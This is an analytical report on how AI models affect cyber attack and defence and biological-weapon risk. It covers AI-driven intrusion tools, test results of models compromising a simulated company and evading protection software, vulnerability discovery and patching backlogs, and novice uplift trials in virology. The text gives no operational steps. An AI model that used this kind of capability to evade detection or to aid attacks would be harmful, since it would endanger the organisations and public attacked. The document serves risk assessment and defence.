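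The closest thing to a measure is a count of ARTEX control panels left visible on the internet. The FBI cites more than 1,600 in early November. Another count, of every panel seen between June and late November, reached 8,427. Of these, 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October, so the withdrawal didn't stop it from spreading. These counts are a poor guide to attacks because some panels belong to researchers and security testers, and a careful criminal would keep a panel hidden.

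The NCSC's statements show that the rise in AI-assisted attacks is recent. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of new flaws. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

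These statements are compatible. The NCSC found that the attackers were using old weaknesses, so AI-assisted attacks could become more common without attackers exploiting more newly discovered flaws. Criminals who used to work by hand may also have switched to AI, which would make AI-assisted attacks rise faster than the total. A marked rise from a very low starting point could still mean few incidents.

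### Does automation help detection more than attack?

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, has argued in the journal *International Security* that attack depends on deception and gains less from automation than detection does. His reasoning is roughly that an intruder has to get a system or its users to accept something false without anyone noticing, and how to do this varies by target. Detection is the more repetitive task of comparing large amounts of activity with what is normal, which machines do well. In an earlier article, *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that speeding up an operation tends to weaken its effects or reduce the attacker's control over them.

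Reports from real attacks partly support him. The NCSC says AI attack tools are noisy and so easy to detect, according to Martin, although it warns that future tools may be designed to hide better. In June *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of AI agents on several simulated networks, similarly found that the agents left warning signs when defences were active. It also found that they were far from reliable at completing a whole attack.

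The success on Zero Energy makes the finding about reliability out of date, but not the one about warning signs. The two Astra models got past automatic protection software, which is a form of deception, using methods they had worked out themselves. This counts against any suggestion that AI can't handle an unfamiliar target. But nobody was there, so the models didn't have to deceive an alert person.

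Detection could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack. The attacker succeeds only 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). If better detection raises the chance of an alert to 10% a step, the attacker succeeds only 3% of the time.

A criminal might still accept those odds. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a 3% success rate would mean paying about $4,900 in model usage for each success. One company's data could easily be worth more than that. The criminal can also attack a hundred companies at once, and it doesn't matter which three attacks succeed. A spy who needs one particular ministry's files has only one target, and a failed attempt puts that target on guard.

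Maschmeyer's argument is therefore stronger for espionage and sabotage than for ordinary crime. It also holds only if someone acts on what the detector finds. When an attack takes less than three hours, an intruder who triggers an alert may have taken the data before anybody reads it.

### Tested capability and observed harm

The known damage from AI-driven attacks is much smaller than the test results would suggest. A model can take over a carefully protected simulated company for $168, yet the clearest harm from AI-driven tools so far is stolen data about some 67,000 people and a disrupted personnel system in Brussels. Sceptics noticed a similar gap earlier in the year. According to the research group Epoch AI, they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, but that GPT-5.5's launch "didn’t lead to a cyber catastrophe".

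Timing explains part of the gap. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. The attacks on South Korean institutions and the Commission came earlier, so they aren't evidence of what criminals could do with it. According to Martin, many attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. The observed harm therefore mostly reflects what weaker or older models can do, while the tests measure the strongest ones with their safeguards removed.

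Attackers may also have had little need for anything stronger. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A criminal who can get into enough companies through old flaws has no reason to pay for original research. As organisations fix those flaws, the ability the Astra models showed on Zero Energy will become more valuable to attackers.

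The tests may also exaggerate how well AI would do against a defended organisation. Zero Energy can't rule this out, because it had no defenders. AISI said in April that its future work would include ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would provide much better evidence. For now, there is strong evidence that AI has made badly maintained systems cheaper and easier to attack, but much weaker evidence that it can beat a competent security team.

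The modest damage so far is not very reassuring. Some thefts will have gone unnoticed or unreported. The FBI also dates the first malicious use of ARTEX only to August, and four months is too short to learn how much harm such tools will do. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, though he may be wrong about the timing.

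## Whether cyber defence can keep pace

The AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited old weaknesses that good security practice would have removed. To keep pace, defenders have to find flaws, repair them, and install the repairs on every computer that runs the faulty code. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but it has helped less with repairing them and installing the repairs.

### From discovery to repair

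Once someone has found a flaw, somebody has to reproduce the problem, rule out a false alarm and judge how much harm an attacker could do with it. A programmer who knows the code then writes a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and the software's maker tests and releases it. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the patch, and many organisations test it on their own systems first.

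According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry usually makes a flaw public 90 days after it is found, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn about the flaw.

AI has sped up the search for vulnerabilities the most. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20% of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

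Confirming vulnerabilities still depends largely on people. In the six months to October 2026, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects, but people reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years. Reviewers presumably start with the flaws that look worst, so the most dangerous ones shouldn't wait that long.

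AI can write patches, but somebody responsible for the code has to accept them. In open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, that person, the maintainer, is often a volunteer. Serious flaws that Anthropic reported to such projects took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, though some may have been minor.

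Installing patches is the hardest step to speed up. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the body that advises the American government on science, explains that it takes coordination between teams and care to avoid side effects. A hospital may have to wait to patch a machine until it can be switched off. A factory may rely on equipment so old that its maker no longer issues patches.

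One flaw Anthropic's model found was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have patched it, but a device using the library stays vulnerable until its maker ships an update and somebody installs it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders repair important software before attackers had a model like Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations got access to the model, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over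 ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how far the serious flaws had got by 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and serious, among those checked | 1,094 |
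| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity, which is one reason people still have to check its findings. The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request.

Only 75 of the reported flaws (14%) had a patch. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project's own code includes a fix, so even these patches may not have reached many users.

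In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed fishy and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

The patching rate is probably low largely because most maintainers were still early in the 90-day window. Some projects also fix flaws without announcing it, which makes the count too low. But Schneier is right that outsiders could not check most of the results. Mozilla's numbers also don't show whether Mythos Preview is better, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

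The security company VulnCheck examined Glasswing's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so its dates were misleading. VulnCheck still considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws. There is good evidence that Glasswing found many real flaws, but much less about how many computers it has made safer.

The programme has since tried to help with the later steps. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and reported that many existing partners were using the model to write patches and check new code before release. In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. The scans add to the reports of maintainers who already have too many, though these maintainers have chosen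 to receive them.

### When defenders find flaws but don't fix them

The earlier illustration of a program with 100 flaws assumed that the defender repairs a flaw as soon as it finds one. Each side found any given flaw with probability *p*, and better searching eventually helped the defender. Suppose instead that the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use any flaw it has found itself, unless the defender has both found and repaired it:

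usable flaws = 100*p*(1 − *rp*)

If 30% of the flaws that the defender finds stay unpatched, *r* is 0.7. The table compares this with faster and slower repair.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All found flaws repaired | 90% repaired | 70% repaired | 50% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 30 | 50 |

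If software has 100 flaws and the defender repairs every one it finds, raising each side's chance of finding a given flaw from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the attacker's usable flaws from 25 to 9. If 30% of the flaws the defender finds stay open, the attacker has about 33 both before and after the same improvement, so slow patching cancels the gain. If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, better searching on both sides never helps the defender.

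These figures are still too favourable to the defender, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its public code before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take about three weeks of skilled work, according to 2017 research cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025).

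To steal anything through an attack on a browser, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious web page, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* But criminals have long had to do this, and many of them are good at it.

Published patches help weak attackers most. Suppose the defender finds 90 of the 100 flaws but has not installed patches for 27 of them, while an attacker can find only 10% of flaws without help. If the attacker learns nothing from the patches, it has about four usable flaws. If the patches are public and the attacker can turn each of the 27 flaws into an attack, it has 28.

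Defenders still have reason to search for flaws, because the flaws already existed and a strong attacker might have found them anyway. But finding a flaw is worth much less if the fix then takes months to reach users.

### Proofs that rule out whole classes of flaw

Another approach, called formal verification, is to prove that a program cannot fail in certain ways, so that nobody has to keep looking for those failures. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and construct a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A small trusted program checks every step of the proof. The proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

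Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by running them on many varied inputs and watching for crashes, but such tests cover only the inputs they try. The researchers turned 239 of the tests into statements about every possible input up to a size limit, and Claude wrote the proofs.

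EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the older tests had missed.

The proofs show that the tested programs will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. They cover only those 239 entry points to the libraries, and they assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the first published proof covering a complete x86 program running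 on Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

A program can also be insecure without ever crashing. For example, a website may run smoothly yet let one customer reset another's password. Such mistakes are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Language models can search for them, but a search doesn't guarantee that none are left.

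To rule out logic bugs, people have to specify the correct behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing these specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI writes proofs cheaply. Their employer sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but it is correct, because a proof is only as reliable as the specification and the model of the computer that it uses.

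Google DeepMind's proofs for the messaging service Signal show how far AI can reduce this problem. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved that the code meets its main security guarantees, such as protecting old messages if someone later steals a key, which is a much stronger result than showing that it won't crash. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People still have to trust those 26,000 lines, but checking them is far easier than checking the rest.

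The Signal proofs also apply to unmodified code, so people already running that version don't need to install anything. Where Claude had to fix a library before proving anything about it, only users who install the fix benefit. Even perfect code would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

### How much time restricted release buys

Restricting a strong model to defenders gives them an advantage until attackers can get something similar. Open-weight models provide one way to measure how long that takes, because their makers can't switch off a criminal's access. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study by Epoch AI, Barry (2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. On Epoch's index of cyber ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.3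 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scores 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a slightly shorter gap of four to seven months, using different tests and slightly older open models. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap and suggest that defenders get about half a year.

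Half a year is enough to deal with one flaw. If a patch takes two weeks to write and users get another 45 days to install it, the process takes about two months. In the slowest case under the industry's timetable, the patch arrives just before the 90 days are up, and the process takes about four and a half months. That is shorter than Epoch's gap but longer than the lower end of AISI's.

At the pace of the past six months, people would need nearly two years just to check the backlog of candidate vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models have found, and the patches would come after that. Many users would also fail to install patches within the 45 days. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

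The head start can also be shorter than the gap suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which scores only three points below Mythos Preview, in the same month that Glasswing began. Attackers who could get around its safeguards didn't have to wait for an open-weight model. The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries, had apparently concluded by June that access limits would not hold. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the group's call for organisations to prepare.

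On the other hand, each new closed model renews the head start. When GLM-5.3 reached 160, the best closed models were already at 171. A company that checks new code with the latest closed model before releasing it can stay ahead for as long as the gap lasts, but this doesn't protect customers still running last year's version.

Lambert thinks people have exaggerated the effects of the head start ending. In early autumn he argued that GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview and been available for over a month without much visible change. He thinks even an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a collapse. By the end of October, after a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", he still largely held this view but admitted he was nervous. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period while the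 industry changes how it handles software.

The evidence so far fits turbulence better than collapse. But Lambert wrote before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and a few months of experience can't rule out something much worse.

### Costs, reliability and complexity

An attacker needs to find only one weak point in a network that the defender must protect in full. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that rising computing costs could make this imbalance worse. Older automated security tools were cheap to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. If the best AI needs a lot of computing for each system it examines, defenders may not be able to afford to run it across their whole network, while an attacker can still afford to use it on one part.

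Prices so far weaken CNAS's argument for large organisations. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168 per test. At that price, a bank with 1,000 separate systems could test them all every month for about $2 million a year. A thorough search would cost more, because the defender wants to find every way in, while the attacker stops at the first. Still, a large bank could probably afford several times that amount. A small firm with five systems would pay $840 a month but might have nobody who could act on the results. CNAS's argument may become stronger again if the next generation of models costs much more to run.

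CNAS's point about reliability is harder to answer. A criminal can use a tool that sometimes crashes the victim's machine, because the victim bears most of the harm. A hospital can't let an AI install patches automatically if one patch in a hundred might shut down its records system. The hospital therefore keeps people involved in patching, which makes its response slower than the attack.

Lohn also includes reliability among the disadvantages of defence. In a 2025 study, he collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 further claims about its character. He then considered how AI would affect each one and identified 44 expected effects. AI could strengthen either side's advantages. Defenders, for example, can redesign and monitor their own networks, while attackers can choose whom to hit and when. Lohn finds no single answer to which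 side AI will help overall.

Counting the effects on each side would not settle the question either, because one large effect could outweigh ten small ones. The list is more useful for showing what the simpler arguments leave out. Murphy and Stone, for example, highlight Lohn's expectation that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend". If AI lets companies write ten times as much code, even a much lower rate of flaws could leave attackers as many to find as before.

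The National Academies are clearer about timing. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it can compress an attacker's work into fewer steps more easily than a defender's. In the longer term, they think defenders could gain a lasting advantage because they can see their own systems from the inside. AI could constantly search and repair those systems and watch for intruders, using information that an attacker would struggle to get.

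The consultation compares the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Security practices improved after major incidents, with help from regulation and insurance. That history suggests that defenders will adapt, but that many will wait until the damage is serious.

CNAS judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, which seems to conflict with the National Academies' view. Both could be right, because agents that can carry out most of an attack became much more capable between the two assessments.

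### Defenders with money and staff

Large technology companies, major banks and some government agencies can probably keep pace, though they face a dangerous period first. They can use better models than most attackers have, repair their own code in days and install the repairs centrally. They can also afford staff to watch for intruders at night, who may stop an attack that gets past their other defences.

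Rich organisations will still have failures. Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and American government reviewers partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. Rich organisations also depend on open-source code that volunteers maintain, and on suppliers who may be careless. Their adaptation lag could plausibly be a year or two, most of it spent on old systems and other people's software.

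### Defenders without them

Most organisations are in a worse position. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In the survey they cite, only 40% of British businesses used two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

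Spending so little may have made sense. A firm whose customer data leaked rarely had to pay for the harm to its customers, and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers had time to attack. AI removes much of the protection that this shortage of attackers gave. Murphy and Stone expect these firms to face more attacks, and sooner after a flaw appears, so catching up with today's best practice may not be enough. Companies also tend to spend more on defence only after being attacked.

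When software makers get better at finding flaws, customers who don't install the patches gain little. In the 100-flaw illustration, suppose the maker and the attacker each find 90% of the flaws. A customer who installs 95% of the patches leaves the attacker about 13 usable flaws, while one who installs 30% leaves about 66.

The best hope for these organisations is to have somebody else do the work. Software that updates itself, or that runs on a large company's servers, can get a patch to every customer without waiting for each one to act. Two-factor authentication and safer default settings also help, and they don't depend on any particular patch. Neither approach does much for a water company's old control system or software that one former employee wrote fifteen years ago. For organisations that rely on such systems, the lag is likely to last years, and some will suffer serious attacks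 before it ends.

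## What AI has added to biological attack

An intruder can carry out nearly all of a cyber attack from a keyboard, but anyone using a disease as a weapon has to work with living material at some point. AI has become very good at the reading, planning and computing in biology. There is much less evidence that it helps people with the physical work, and the best trial of this used models that were current in mid-2025.

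### From knowledge to a weapon

An attacker first has to plan what to make and how. They then have to get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent in a form that stays dangerous, and release it where it will reach people. They also have to keep all of this secret, and failure at any stage can end the attempt.

Two kinds of AI could help an attacker. General models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude can answer questions, write plans, suggest why an experiment failed and work as agents. Biological design tools are narrower. They are trained on large collections of protein structures or genetic sequences, and they propose new molecules or predict what a change to an existing one will do. A beginner can use a general model straight away, but a design tool is of little use to someone who can't make and test what it proposes. Neither kind supplies the materials,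 and companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders.

### Tests against expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest OpenAI model a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. SecureBio is a biosecurity research group whose staff helped create the test.

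The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. Each question has several statements, and a person or model earns credit only for identifying every true one. If a question has five statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22). To score 61%, a model has to judge each statement correctly about 91% of the time. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike in a real laboratory, could not consult colleagues.

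Even so, the models can clearly answer many practical virology questions correctly. Their progress on such questions may be slowing, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test and lower on two others. These scores exclude questions a model refused to answer, so they measure what it can answer rather than what it will answer for an ordinary user.

### Novices with and without AI

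Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than with the other tools available, so testing the model alone can't measure it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift for 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

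*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably includes some statistical adjustment. AI helped a lot by either measure, but the novices still got most of the tasks wrong.

The best evidence from a physical laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience a set of tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A random half could use the internet and AI models with the safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

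Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

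The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. But the upper end of the range makes it unlikely that these models gave novices close to a fourfold advantage in the laboratory.

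### Why high scores and small uplift can both be true

The age of the models does not explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Both studies of novices included o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists, yet people with access to it mostly failed to complete the laboratory work.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions and include the relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could examine pictures of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things.

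The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part to as much as 41%.

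If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, a better model could help with this kind of failure without improving anyone's laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

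A large improvement in one stage can also leave the overall chance of success small. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of getting the design right and a 5% chance of then completing the laboratory work, for a 1% chance overall. If AI raises the first chance to 80% and doesn't change the second, the overall chance quadruples but is still only 4%.

The table shows which models each result applies to. As of December 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with the year's newer models appears to have been published.

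| Study | What it tested | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices doing biology tasks on computers | Mostly from the first half of 2025, including o3 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices doing laboratory work for eight weeks | Mainly mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| SecureBio | AI alone, answering virology questions | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | About 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts |

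GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last few weeks of the laboratory trial, and it is now well behind the best models. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 chatbots but a poor guide to what a novice could do with an agent today. RAND's cyber tests suggest that novices gain far more from agents than from chatbots, but the same may not be true in biology, where an agent usually needs a person to do the physical lab work.

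### What agents can do in 2026

AI agents have become strong at computational biology. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological safeguards removed, to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers that describe them. It scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published results in some cases. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of a set of data-analysis problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve.

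Design tools are improving too, but more gradually. Teran describes an open-source protein design tool, released in December 2025, that runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. But models trained on biological sequences still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, including predicting how mutations will affect viruses. A tool that is excellent at designing proteins for medicine can therefore be unreliable at the tasks that most worry biosecurity experts.

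AI agents could make biological design tools easier for non-specialists to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) found that agents can already manage the first steps of working with these tools. They recommend testing whether agents can also produce useful designs, which is much harder than getting a program to run. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts could use agents to try far more designs. If so, AI would allow more people to attempt this work and the most skilled to achieve more.

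Planning a whole experiment is still difficult for the models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether they could design complete experiments for assembling and copying DNA. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, at 30.6%, and passed 27% of the 50 tasks that required a full written procedure. With ten attempts at each of those tasks, it solved 36. The failed plans usually contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught, and rarely lacked basic knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute similarly found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

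AI agents can sometimes use a robot to do laboratory work that would otherwise need a person's hands. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. It made mistakes in the robot's command language but corrected them after receiving the error messages, and all three experiments worked. This is an advance on giving advice, but joining DNA is a routine procedure, and the researchers already had a robot and the right materials.

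### The missing trials of trained scientists

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much AI helps trained scientists with this kind of laboratory work. Novices are a natural group to study because there are so many of them, but most are far from being able to build a weapon. A trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps.

Experts would probably gain more from the same model. They know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and can carry out a correct one. They could also benefit more from repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra found a working procedure for 72% of the *BenchBench-Cloning* tasks when it had ten tries, but someone has to work out which of the ten will work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that scientists could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge when they move into a neighbouring field. However, an expert may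 already know most of what a model can offer.

The available examples don't establish what AI has added to biological attack. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. That figure measures the improvement in one procedure, not how much more a scientist achieves with AI than without it. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that the company considered risky. These cases show that trained people bring risky work to AI models, but not how much the models helped.

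The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. No ethical trial can test the production and release of a dangerous agent. In other ways, the trial may have made the work harder than an attacker would find it, because participants worked alone, could not study at home and had only 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four full-time weeks.

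### How developers rate their models

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical", a higher level, for cyber security, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company therefore thinks the model is closer to giving attackers extreme abilities in computing than in biology.

Anthropic and OpenAI had reached similar conclusions about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In Teran's summary, both companies judged that their models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in developing a new catastrophic weapon. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk with its safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

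One test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports the second half of that judgement. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas using a version without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their finding that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. But the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate somebody without specialist knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model. An attacker also doesn't need a new idea if a known disease is enough.

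These ratings are partly precautionary. A company may choose a high rating because it can't rule out serious uplift, even if nobody has shown it. OpenAI also tested how much of a simulated multi-week laboratory project the model could run without help, but said it had no threshold yet for what would be concerning.

### Will laboratory skill remain the main barrier?

Many people expect biology to stay difficult because so much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that it is learned by practice and hard to write down. The laboratory trial partly supports this view, since about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks, with or without AI, even though they were given the equipment. Experts Teran interviewed also described automated laboratories as inflexible. In one project, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through a company's automated laboratory, but such facilities mostly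 repeat particular kinds of work and can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

Jia, Bostock and Mak say in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that this view treats very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

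The trial supports part of this argument too. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skills. But the whole sequence can be hard even if each basic skill is learnable, and few novices completed it in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues are probably right that inexperience alone is a weak long-term defence, especially against somebody with a year to practise. They work with SecureBio, as do some of the researchers behind the computer-based trial and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, so these sources are not fully independent.

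Automation could also weaken the barrier. Teran reports that experts expect systems over the next two to five years that design molecules, test them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle, which might remove the need for much laboratory expertise. Access would then depend on who owned the machines. A company that runs an automated laboratory for customers can refuse a suspicious project, but it has much less control over a robot it has sold.

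Open-weight models add to the concern. If they trail the best closed models in biology by about half a year, as they do in cyber security, anyone can already download a better model than those used in the laboratory trial. But the models in the trial gave novices little help, and nobody has measured how much more the newer ones would give.

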